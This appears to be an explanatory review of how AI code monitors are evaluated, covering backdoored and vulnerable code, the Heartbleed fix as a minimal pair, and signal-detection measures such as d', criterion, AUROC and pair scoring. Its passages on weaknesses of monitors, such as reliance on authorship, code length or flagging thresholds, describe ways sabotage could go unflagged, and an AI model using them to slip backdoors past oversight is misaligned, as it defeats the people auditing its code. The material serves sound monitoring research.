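# Can AI monitors tell sabotaged code from nearly identical harmless code?

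## What a code monitor does and why near-identical code is the hard test

A code monitor is an AI model that reads what another AI system has written or done and judges whether it looks harmful. Developers use monitors because language models now write more software than people can check line by line. Much of the research on monitors belongs to AI control, a branch of AI safety that studies how to get useful output from a capable model even if it is trying to cause harm. *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a weaker model that the developer trusts reads each output of a stronger, untrusted model, and a person audits whatever the weaker model flags.

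A monitor's input depends on its job. Debsarkar and Nahata gave theirs a programming problem and a Python solution with the comments removed. A monitor that looks for security holes may get a single function and no description of the task. A monitor that watches a working agent gets a record of the commands the agent ran and the files it changed, and sometimes its written reasoning.

A code monitor returns a verdict or a suspicion score. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, required each answer to declare the function vulnerable or not vulnerable on the first line, then give a short justification. Debsarkar and Nahata asked for a suspicion score, a whole number from 0 to 100. A score alone doesn't determine what to do with a program, so whoever runs the monitor also has to choose a flagging threshold, the score above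 which an item is flagged. For their main comparison of catch rates, Debsarkar and Nahata set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 2% of the harmless programs.

Some monitors review an action before it runs, so a flag can stop it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in a restricted environment called a sandbox, and a separate agent must approve any action that would reach outside it. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The reviewer checks for more than sabotage, since an honest agent can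 also try something too risky to run unattended. Other monitors read transcripts of finished work, where a flag can only start an investigation.

Both kinds of monitor are in everyday use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's layered internal system: classifiers that read a model's internal activations, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers deploy internally. So it matters a lot what a monitor is reacting to when it flags code.

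### Sabotage, backdoors, vulnerabilities and bugs

Sabotage is when a system appears to carry out its task but deliberately does part of it wrongly or dangerously. The form that researchers test most often in code is the backdoor. A backdoored program behaves correctly except on a particular input, called the trigger, where it does something harmful or wrong. For example, a program might compute the right postage for all parcels except those of one exact weight (the trigger), for which it charges nothing.

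A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data. Most vulnerabilities are accidents, though someone could plant one on purpose. An ordinary bug is an unintended fault of any kind, and many bugs are no use to an attacker.

Intent is what separates these categories, and intent is not visible in code. If a careless programmer and a saboteur both leave out the same check, they produce the same file. A monitor that sees only the file has nothing with which to tell them apart. (A record of actions or of reasoning may help, which is one reason to supply it.)

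Tests of monitors therefore label code by its behaviour. Debsarkar and Nahata count a backdoor as working if the program passes the problem's public tests but its output differs from an honest solution's when the trigger is present. They know the flaw was deliberate because they asked a model to write one, but they base the label on the output.

Vulnerability labels usually come from repairs. When maintainers fix a security hole, they record the change as a commit, which preserves the code before and after. Dataset builders label the earlier version vulnerable and the later one harmless. This works only if the commit fixed the hole and changed nothing else, but commits often include other changes. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports hand checks of six older datasets, in which between 24% and 60% of the functions labeled vulnerable actually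 were. The paper's own dataset, PrimeVul, uses stricter rules. One rule accepts a function only if it was the only one the commit changed, and another matches functions against the expert description in the public vulnerability record. In samples of 50, the labels from these two rules were correct 86% and 92% of the time, respectively.

Much of this research therefore uses accidental vulnerabilities as a proxy for sabotage. The proxy is reasonable to the extent that detecting either one takes the same skill, which is finding the few lines that make the program do the wrong thing. It is weaker if saboteurs choose faults unlike the ones people make by mistake, and a collection of old security fixes cannot show whether they would.

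### A pair from a published fix

The Heartbleed bug shows how small the difference can be. It sat for two years in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encrypted connections, until its discoverers and the OpenSSL team made it public in April 2014. The faulty code handled "heartbeat" messages, by which one computer checks that another is still there. The sender transmits some data, along with a number giving the length of that data, and the receiver sends the same data back. Here is the heart of the function before and after the repair, abridged and with new comments:

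```c
/* BEFORE */
n2s(p, payload);           /* read the length the sender states */
pl = p;
...
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);   /* copy that many bytes into the reply */

/* AFTER */
n2s(p, payload);
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
    return 0;              /* states more than it contains: ignore it */
pl = p;
...
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);
```

The earlier version doesn't check the stated length. Someone could send five bytes, state a length of 60,000, and get back the five bytes followed by whatever was next to them in the server's memory, which might include passwords or private encryption keys. The new lines are a bounds check. They add up the size the message should have (one byte for its type, two for the length, the data, and at least sixteen of padding) and compare the total with the number of bytes that arrived.

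To tell the versions apart, a monitor has to recognize that `payload` comes from an untrusted source, trace it to the copying line, and check whether any code in between compares it with the message's actual size. No line in the faulty version is wrong by itself, and the copying line, which looks dangerous, is identical in both. A monitor that treats memory copying in network code as generally suspicious would flag both versions, and one that treats OpenSSL as careful, well-reviewed software would clear both. One of OpenSSL's four core developers reviewed the original change and missed the fault, so the task isn't easy for people either.

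Two pieces of code like these form a minimal pair, in which one is harmful or faulty, the other is not, and they otherwise differ as little as possible. Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul partly to supply many such pairs, and *Learning to Focus* (2025) reports that the two versions share at least 80% of their code. Heartbleed is fairly typical of such collections. Of the 187 PrimeVul pairs in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), 28 repair a read outside the bounds of a piece of memory, as Heartbleed's fix did, and another 46 repair a write outside them. Heartbleed itself would make a poor test item, because it is so famous that a current model may recognise it. Cichoń and Dmitruk raise the same worry about less famous pairs, most of which were public before the models they tested existed.

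An honest and a backdoored solution to the same problem can differ in many ways besides the backdoor, so they aren't necessarily a minimal pair. In the backdoor dataset that Debsarkar and Nahata studied, the two programs for each problem have an average character similarity of only 0.61 because different authors wrote them from scratch. When the researchers had a model add a backdoor to its own honest solution, the average rose to 0.93. With pairs this similar, a monitor has much less to go on besides the backdoor itself.

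Near-identical pairs can still differ in length, because fixes mostly add code. In the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk collected, the repaired function is longer 87.5% of the time, so anyone with both functions could identify the vulnerable one that often by picking the version with fewer characters.

### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

A monitor's hit rate, or catch rate, is the share of harmful or faulty items that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, which many papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags. The two have to be reported together because the hit rate alone shows very little. A monitor that flags everything has a hit rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%.

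Harmless code is far more common than harmful code, so even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of review work. Debsarkar and Nahata found that Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, caught 78% of one set of verified backdoors when its threshold was set to give a 2% false-alarm rate. Suppose a monitor with those rates reads 10,000 programs, ten of them sabotaged. It will flag about eight of the ten, along with about 200 harmless programs that someone has to review. For this reason, Ding and colleagues propose fixing the false-alarm rate first, for example at 0.5%, and then counting how many vulnerabilities the detector misses.

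A single overall score tends to hide a detector's failures. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high for a detector that rarely flags anything if most of the code is harmless. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right 97% of the time.

F1 is a common alternative, and on balanced data it rewards the opposite habit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) and the hit rate. Take a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, and a monitor that flags a fraction *p* of the items at random, without reading them. Its precision is 0.5 and its hit rate is *p*, so

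F1 = (2 × 0.5 × *p*) / (0.5 + *p*) = 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*).

This grows with *p* and reaches 0.67 when the monitor flags everything. Real models score about that high at best. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave seven well-known models 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, and the highest F1 was 0.67, from OpenAI's gpt-5.2, which flagged both functions in 82% of the pairs.

A monitor can have a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate on a test without detecting the harm itself, if the harmful and harmless items also differ in some other way, such as who wrote them or what problem they solve. Debsarkar and Nahata showed that a simple word-count classifier, which does not analyze what a program does, outranked 20 of 24 AI monitors on a standard backdoor test in which people wrote the harmless programs and language models wrote the backdoored ones. They did not show that the monitors themselves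 rely on authorship, but a good score on that test can't rule it out.

Minimal pairs are the hard test because they remove most of these other routes. Both versions have the same project and purpose, nearly the same wording, and usually the same style. A monitor that relies only on the shared text will classify both versions the same way and get one of them wrong.

The published figures imply that gpt-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions (its hit rate) and 84% of the repaired ones (its false-alarm rate). On the same 1,000 pairs, the open model qwen3-coder had a hit rate of 51% and a false-alarm rate of 44%. The margin by which each model flagged vulnerable functions more often than repaired ones was about the same, 9 percentage points for gpt-5.2 and 7 for qwen3-coder. Most of the difference between their hit rates comes from gpt-5.2 flagging code much more readily, so comparing hit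 rates alone would exaggerate its advantage as a detector.

Any monitor can be assessed on its ability to discriminate and its flagging threshold. A monitor can discriminate if the harmful version gives it more evidence of harm than the harmless version does. Its threshold is how much evidence it needs before it flags code. Whoever runs a monitor that gives scores can easily change the threshold, but doing so won't make the monitor better at discriminating. Psychophysics, the experimental study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, has long measured these separately, using d-prime for the ability to discriminate and the criterion for the threshold.

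## Separating the ability to discriminate from the readiness to flag

Signal detection theory, the part of psychophysics that supplies d-prime and the criterion, grew out of Gustav Fechner's 1860 proposal that random noise in the nervous system makes a weight feel slightly heavier on one lift than on the next. A person comparing 20 grams with 18 will therefore sometimes pick the wrong one. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory*, this idea made errors informative, because their frequency shows how far apart the two sensations are. Radar engineers and psychologists turned it into a general theory of yes/no decisions in the early 1950s. The standard texts are David Green and John Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) and Neil Macmillan and Douglas Creelman's *Detection Theory: A User's Guide* (1991, with later editions).

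The theory applies wherever someone has to sort cases into two kinds on imperfect evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example close to code review. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Usually this is because they become less ready to call an item faulty, so a manager who assumed they could no longer see the faults would choose the wrong remedy.

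### Two distributions and a criterion

Suppose a monitor reduces each piece of code to one quantity, the amount of evidence that the code is harmful. Harmful code produces more evidence on average, but some harmless programs look alarming, perhaps because they delete files for a good reason, and some backdoored programs look ordinary. The evidence therefore forms two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, one for harmless code and one, higher on the scale, for harmful code.

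The monitor flags every item whose evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. A flag is a hit if the item is harmful and a false alarm if it is harmless. An item that passes is a miss if it is harmful and a correct rejection if it is harmless. The hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* determine the other two rates, which are 1 − *H* for misses and 1 − *F* for correct rejections.

Lowering the criterion raises *H* and *F* together, and raising it lowers both. As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, *H* can rise while *F* falls only if the distributions overlap less. The measure d-prime, written d′, captures this separation as the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The measure c is the distance from the criterion to the point midway between the means. The formulas are

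d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas for d′ and c follow from placing the mean for harmless code at 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the criterion at *k*. The share of harmless items above *k* is *F*, so *k* = −z(*F*). The mean for harmful code is at d′, and the share of harmful items above *k* is *H*, so d′ − *k* = z(*H*). Adding the two equations gives the formula for d′, and subtracting the midpoint, d′/2, from *k* gives the formula for c.

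Here are two invented monitors:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.11 |
| c | +0.22 | −0.59 |
| Accuracy if half the items are harmful | 85% | 81.5% |

For Monitor A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of +0.22. The two monitors discriminate equally well, even though Monitor B has the higher hit rate and Monitor A has the higher accuracy. If Monitor A's operator lowered its flagging threshold until its false-alarm rate reached 0.32, its hit rate would also be about 0.95.

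A positive c means the monitor tends to pass items, and a negative c means it tends to flag them. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, which reverses the meaning of c's sign. A d′ of 0 means the monitor can't tell the two kinds apart. A clearly negative d′ means harmless items produce more evidence of harm than harmful ones do, which no choice of criterion could cause.

In people, some of the spread comes from the nervous system. A monitor can give the same code exactly the same score every time, as *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found when re-scoring code with open models. All the spread then comes from differences between the items. So d′ depends on both the monitor and the set of items. The same monitor can have a high d′ on unrelated programs and a d′ near 0 on minimal pairs.

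The choice of measure matters for gpt-5.2 and qwen3-coder, whose margins in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test were similar, at 9 and 7 points. The formulas give a d′ of about 0.5 for gpt-5.2 and 0.2 for qwen3-coder, because gpt-5.2's rates lie near the top of the scale, where the same difference in percentage points covers more standard deviations. Comparing monitors by margin alone assumes that a looser criterion adds the same amount to both rates. The two models differ much more in c, which is about −1.2 for gpt-5.2 and +0.1 for qwen3-coder.

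### When a rate is 0 or 1

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Code monitors can come close to these rates. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes tests on 2,740 Java samples in which some small-model setups flagged nearly everything, with false-alarm rates of at least 99.4%.

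The usual remedy is a small correction to the counts. The log-linear version adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of harmful and harmless items. Suppose a monitor flags all 50 harmful items in a test and 5 of 50 harmless ones. The corrected rates are 50.5/51 and 5.5/51, and d′ is 3.57. Another method changes only the extreme rate, replacing the hit rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of harmful items, and gives a d′ of 3.61. Stanislaw and Todorov call the second method the most common, but they cite simulations in which it was biased and the log-linear one worked reasonably well.

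Neither method can recover the true value. If the same monitor flagged all 500 harmful items and 50 of 500 harmless ones, its log-linear d′ would be 4.37, even though both raw rates are unchanged. So when a monitor makes no errors of one kind, its d′ depends partly on the size of the test.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

A monitor that gives a score has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for every flagging threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side. It runs from the corner where the monitor flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A monitor that guesses produces a diagonal line between these corners, and a better monitor produces a curve that bows further towards the top left. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its curve without changing the curve.

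The area under the curve, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If the two distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide, AUROC and d′ carry the same information:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

The √2 appears because AUROC compares two independent scores. Each has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, with a mean of d′. The difference is above zero with the probability that corresponds to d′/√2 on the bell curve. For Monitors A and B this comes to 0.93. For gpt-5.2's d′ of about 0.5 it comes to only 0.63. (The derivation doesn't cover the two members of a minimal pair, whose scores are not independent because they share most of their code.)

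The distributions may not be equally wide. Harmful code could easily vary more than harmless code, since some sabotage is blatant and some is subtle. The test for this is to plot z(*H*) against z(*F*) at many thresholds. Bell-shaped distributions produce a straight line on this plot, the z-ROC, and its slope *s* is the standard deviation for harmless items divided by the standard deviation for harmful ones. If *s* isn't 1, the measure to use is d_a, which expresses the distance between the means in terms of an average of the two widths:

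d_a = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × (z(*H*) − *s* × z(*F*))

When *s* is 1, this reduces to d′. AUROC needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, which is why the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says it is often the more robust choice for applied work.

When the slope is below 1, d′ can vary widely with the false-alarm rate. For a monitor with an AUROC of 0.93 and a slope of 0.6, the ordinary formula gives a d′ of 2.7 at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 1.7 at a rate of 50%. An analyst could easily mistake this for a difference in ability. A monitor that returns only a verdict provides a single point, which isn't enough to find the slope, so its d′ rests on the assumption that the slope is 1, and nobody can check that from those data. Comparing the d′ of two such monitors is riskiest when their criteria are far apart, as they are for gpt-5.2 and qwen3-coder.

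### What happens when sabotage is rare

None of these measures depends on how common harmful code is, but the usefulness of a flag does. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 programs, and one in 1,000 is harmful. Monitor A flags 80 of the 100 harmful programs and 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, and reviewers have to read about 125 harmless programs for each harmful one they find. Monitor B catches 15 more harmful programs but also raises almost 22,000 more false alarms.

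The general formula for precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

precision = *πH* / (*πH* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

where *π* is the share of items that are harmful. When *π* is tiny, precision depends mostly on *F*. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about attacks on computer systems in 2000 and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's performance.

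Test sets tend to hide the problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that behave abnormally, often because an attacker has taken them over. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, between 16% and 86% of cases were attacks or anomalies. The researchers also trained a simple detector with an AUROC of 0.879. That sounds good, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, only 0.4% would be correct.

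Precision also depends on the type of harmless item. At the same 2% attack rate, that detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were "hard negatives", which it flagged far more often. The harmless half of a minimal pair is about as hard as a negative can be. The false-alarm rate on minimal pairs therefore helps measure discrimination but poorly predicts how many false alarms a monitor would raise on ordinary code.

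For these reasons, researchers often compare hit rates at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, as Ding and colleagues propose. This allows a fair comparison between monitors that differ in how readily they flag code, and it uses the only part of the ROC curve where an operator would have few enough false alarms to handle. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, reject F1 because it changes with the share of harmful cases, which is much higher in benchmarks than in the real world. They report the hit rate with false alarms held below 10%. Jha scores monitors of backdoored code on the part of the ROC curve below the same 10% limit, because people would audit only the most suspicious items.

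Even a 10% limit on false alarms is lenient, because if one program in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with that false-alarm rate has a precision of at most 1%. Holding Monitor A to a false-alarm rate of 1% would cut its hit rate from 80% to 42%, and holding it to 0.1% would cut it to 17%, assuming equally wide distributions. With a slope of 0.6 and the same AUROC, the hit rate at 0.1% would be 46%. AUROC therefore can't replace a measured hit rate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that draws partly on a model's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of its targets at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, short of the 80% the study required.

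Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless code. With 200 harmless programs, a single false alarm is 0.5%. Coarse scores are another difficulty, because many harmless programs can tie at the threshold. Debsarkar and Nahata handled ties by flagging every program above the threshold and a random fraction of those exactly at it, which brings the false-alarm rate to the intended value.

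Two models can also rank cases about equally well but differ in how readily they flag them. Abbasi and colleagues ran the same released monitoring prompt, AlignmentCheck, on Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On recorded agent sessions, their AUROCs were 0.930 and 0.934, respectively. Llama flagged 90% of the hijacked sessions and 17% of the harmless ones, while Claude flagged 88% and 4%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, about 10% of Llama's alerts would be correct, compared with 32% of Claude's.

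### Does the theory fit language models?

The theory was built for human observers, and its usefulness here depends on whether d′ and c can be separated in a language model as they can in people. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on trivia questions rather than code. Three small models each answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, makes the model pick unlikely words more often.

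In this set-up, a correct answer counted as signal and an incorrect one as noise. The evidence was the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words of its own answer, which is roughly how predictable the answer was to the model. Cacioli expected temperature to act like a payoff in human experiments. People who are paid more for each hit say yes more often but don't get better at telling signal from noise, so their criterion shifts while their sensitivity stays the same.

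Changing the temperature affected both the models' ability to discriminate and their criterion. Between the lowest and highest settings, AUROC rose by 0.071 to 0.146, depending on the model and the question set, while the study had counted a change of at most 0.016 as no real change. The criterion went from about −2.88 to about −1.40. The answers also got worse, with one model's accuracy falling from 59% to 34%. AUROC rose because the higher temperature produced different answers with a wider spread of log-probabilities, which happened to separate right answers from wrong ones better, and not because the models knew more. In a human experiment, by contrast, changing the payoff does not change the tone or weight being judged.

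The equal-width assumption also failed. The z-ROC slope ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 across the 42 conditions. A slope below 1 means that the evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones. In human recognition memory, the slope is typically about 0.80.

Cacioli then checked the results against a forced-choice test, in which each model picked the correct answer from four options. The table shows the three measures for one set of questions, with AUROC and d_a at a temperature of 1.0:

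| Model | AUROC | d_a | Forced-choice d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base version | 0.836 | 1.45 | 1.91 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.773 | 1.39 | 3.31 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.713 | 1.97 | 2.85 |

Each measure puts a different model first. Cacioli reports that forced-choice d′ exceeded d_a by 1.9 on average across subject areas, though the gaps in the table are 0.5, 1.9 and 0.9. The measures disagree partly because the instruction-tuned models got 97.5% and 94.5% of the forced choices right, and near 100% a small change in accuracy makes a large change in d′. Mistral's d_a is also unstable, dropping to about 1.5 when the scores are grouped differently. If its evidence were bell-shaped, a d_a of 1.97 would imply an AUROC of 0.92, far above the 0.71 that Cacioli measured. The paper also defines *s* in its d_a formula as noise over signal but puts it where signal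 over noise belongs. The AUROC figures are therefore more reliable than the d_a figures. Both also depend on automatic scoring, which a hand check found had marked 30.1% of correct answers as wrong.

Another of Cacioli's checks is relevant to the choice of harmless items. d_a was close to 0 in most conditions when the signal was correct answers from the answer key and the noise was the models' own wrong answers. It was between 1.7 and 3.4 when the noise was randomly chosen wrong answers. The models' own errors were fluent, and log-probability reflects fluency as well as truth.

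The trouble with temperature is less serious for a monitor, because its settings don't change the code it reviews. Two studies that held the material fixed found a cleaner separation between c and d′. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open models whether German texts were by a person or an AI, and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. Raising that share from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14, though the change in d′ was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons. In 24 comparisons c didn't move at all, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts.

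Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied refusals in 13 models, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. Average c was 0.55 under prompts that told the model to answer directly and 0.30 under prompts that told it to refuse unsafe requests, and every model showed a drop. Average d′ also differed between some prompts, such as 2.46 under the direct-answer prompts and 2.25 under prompts to rely on evidence. This difference of 0.21 is close to the 0.25 shift in c, so the main evidence for the claim in the paper's title is the consistency of the shift in c across models.

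Cacioli, however, found that telling models to be cautious barely moved the criterion, c, and lowered sensitivity, d_a, by 0.11 to 0.25. None of these experiments used code, so it is unclear how far a prompt could shift a code monitor's criterion without also changing its ability to discriminate. Laubrock treats the criterion as a property of the model and the prompt together, and compares versions of a model only on identical prompts. The same precaution makes sense for code monitors, because the effect of a change in wording could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in ability.

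## How pairs are shown to a monitor and scored

Researchers test AI models on pairs of code in three ways. They can show the model one version at a time and ask whether it is harmful. They can show both versions together and make the model pick the faulty one, which psychophysicists call two-alternative forced choice. Or they can have the model score each version separately and check whether the faulty one scored higher, which is within-pair ranking.

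| Design | What the monitor reads | What it returns | Does it need a criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | One version | A verdict | Yes |
| Forced choice | Both versions | Its choice of the faulty one | No, but it may favor a position |
| Within-pair ranking | One version | A score | No |

### What each design asks of the monitor

Judging each version alone is closest to a monitor's real work. The monitor has no second version to compare, so it has to decide whether the evidence it has is enough to flag the code. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran their main test this way. They gave the model each function three times and took the majority verdict, because a model's answers to the same question can vary between runs.

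Forced choice removes the need to decide how much evidence is enough. In a typical vision experiment, a faint light appears at the top or bottom of a screen, and the person has to say which, even if they think they saw nothing. Someone who would deny seeing any of the lights may still pick the right position far more than half the time, which shows that they can detect the lights but have a strict criterion for reporting them.

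The same design is common in tests of AI "judges", models that assess other models' work. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each pair, and had 26 models choose between them without allowing ties. The two answers are usually separate attempts at a task, so they aren't minimal pairs. The test also guarantees the judge that exactly one answer is right, and an operator's monitor would have no such guarantee about the code it reads.

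Within-pair ranking scores the two versions separately but needs no threshold, because only the order of the scores matters. Suppose a monitor gives three harmless programs scores of 20, 50 and 80, and their harmful partners 21, 51 and 81. It ranks every pair correctly, but flagging every score above 50 would catch only two of the three harmful programs and flag one harmless one. Cichoń and Dmitruk likewise note of their own ranking results that ranking requires only a signal that changes when the code is patched, which is less than an absolute verdict requires.

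A monitor can also pass forced choice and ranking more easily on length alone, because fixes usually make the harmless version longer. A suspicion score that falls slightly as code gets longer will rank most pairs correctly. A monitor that sees only one version can't compare lengths.

### Forced choice and the area under the ROC curve

A monitor with a d′ of 1 scores higher in forced choice than when it judges items alone, even though it is no better at discriminating, because each decision uses evidence from two items instead of one. Suppose it judges items alone, half of them are harmful, and its criterion is midway between the two means. Its hit rate is then 69% and its false-alarm rate is 31%, so 69% of its verdicts are correct. In forced choice it picks the item with more evidence of harm, and this is the harmful item 76% of the time, by the same calculation that converts d′ to AUROC.

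In 1964, David Green proved more generally that the proportion correct in forced choice equals the area under the ROC curve. If a harmless item has evidence *k*, the chance that a random harmful item has more evidence is the hit rate for a criterion placed at *k*. The chance of a correct choice is therefore the average of these hit rates over all the harmless items. Lowering the criterion past the harmless items one by one raises the false-alarm rate from 0 to 1 in equal steps, so this average is the area under the curve.

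The proof assumes that the observer always chooses the item with more evidence and has no preference for either position. It also assumes that the two items are independent draws, and that each provides the same evidence in a pair as it would alone. It doesn't require bell-shaped distributions.

Minimal pairs break the independence assumption, because the versions share most of their code. If both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide, and the two versions' scores have a correlation of *r*, the proportion correct is the area to the left of

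d′ / √(2(1 − *r*))

on the standard bell curve. With a d′ of 0.2 and no correlation, that is 56%, which is also the AUROC. With a correlation of 0.9 it is 67%, although the AUROC is still 56%. In effect, the comparison cancels out whatever makes both versions look suspicious. A good ranking score on minimal pairs therefore can't be read as an AUROC, and it does not show that any single threshold would work across different programs.

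The assumption about equal evidence can also fail, because a model that reads two versions together can focus on the differences. Jiang and colleagues compared forced choice with scoring each program separately from 1 to 5. Ten models gave both programs the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, ranked 46% of pairs correctly and 7% wrongly, and tied on the rest. If a coin flip settled each tie, it would be right 69% of the time, compared with 77% in forced choice. Coarse scores explain part of that gap, but they can't explain the result for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which scored the wrong program higher in 31% of pairs and the right one higher in only 21%, yet got 67% right in forced choice.

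### Four outcomes for a pair

When a monitor judges each version alone, its two verdicts on a pair can combine in four ways. Ding and colleagues introduced this scoring with PrimeVul, and later studies have kept their labels:

| Outcome | Faulty version | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| P-C, correct | Flagged | Cleared |
| P-V, both called vulnerable | Flagged | Flagged |
| P-B, both called benign | Cleared | Cleared |
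| P-R, reversed | Cleared | Flagged |

Pair-correct is the share of pairs with the outcome P-C. The net score, which Cichoń and Dmitruk use alongside it, is P-C minus P-R.

The hit rate is P-C plus P-V, and the false-alarm rate is P-R plus P-V. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate cancels P-V and leaves P-C minus P-R, which is the net score. Anyone with those two rates can therefore calculate the net score without knowing which functions are paired.

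Pair-correct depends on how a monitor's two verdicts combine within each pair, and it can favor the more erratic monitor. Suppose two monitors both have a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The first judges the two versions independently, so it gets 36% of pairs correct (0.6 × 0.6) and 16% reversed. The second gives both versions the same verdict in 80% of pairs and is right about all the others, so it gets 20% correct and none reversed. The first has the higher pair-correct, but both have a net score of 20 points. Similarly, in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, the small model qwen3-8b got 21% of pairs correct and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18%, but qwen3-8b reversed 11% of pairs and Opus reversed 2%.

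### A null model that flags at a fixed rate

To interpret these scores, Cichoń and Dmitruk compare them with a null model that flags every version with the same probability *p*, whatever the code. Its two verdicts are independent, so the four outcomes are:

P-V = *p*²

P-B = (1 − *p*)²

P-C = *p*(1 − *p*)

P-R = (1 − *p*)*p*

Under the null model, P-C and P-R are equal, so the net score is zero for every value of *p*. At *p* = 0.5, each of the four outcomes occurs in 25% of pairs. At *p* = 0.9, the model flags both versions in 81% of pairs, clears both in 1%, and gets 9% correct and 9% reversed.

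The pair-correct score that a monitor could get by chance depends on how often it flags. A monitor that flags 90% of everything could expect only 9% by chance, so a coin flip's 25% would be the wrong baseline for it. Of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, 65 scored below 25%, but many of those still had a net score clearly above zero.

F1 on single functions rewards flagging more often, even when a monitor ignores the code. The null model, which flags functions at random with probability *p*, has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + 2*p*). Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases its F1 from 0.50 to 0.64 but lowers its pair-correct score from 25% to 9%. A researcher who saw only the F1 scores might conclude that the model with *p* = 0.9 was the better detector.

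The net score is a fairer measure, but it still depends on the criterion. Monitor A from the previous section has a net score of 70 points. Raising its criterion until the false-alarm rate is 0.1% cuts the score to about 17 points without changing d′. A net score near zero may therefore come from poor discrimination or from an extreme criterion, and the flag rate helps to tell which.

The net score also converts to a ranking score. If a coin flip settles the pairs in which both versions get the same verdict, the proportion ranked correctly is

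P-C + (P-V + P-B)/2 = 0.5 + (net score)/2.

A net score of 12 points is equivalent to ranking 56% of pairs correctly. Cichoń and Dmitruk use this conversion to compare a model's verdicts with other signals from the same model.

Small differences in any of these scores mean little at the usual test sizes. For pair-correct, Cichoń and Dmitruk's 95% intervals were about 5 points either way with 200 pairs and 2.5 points with 1,000.

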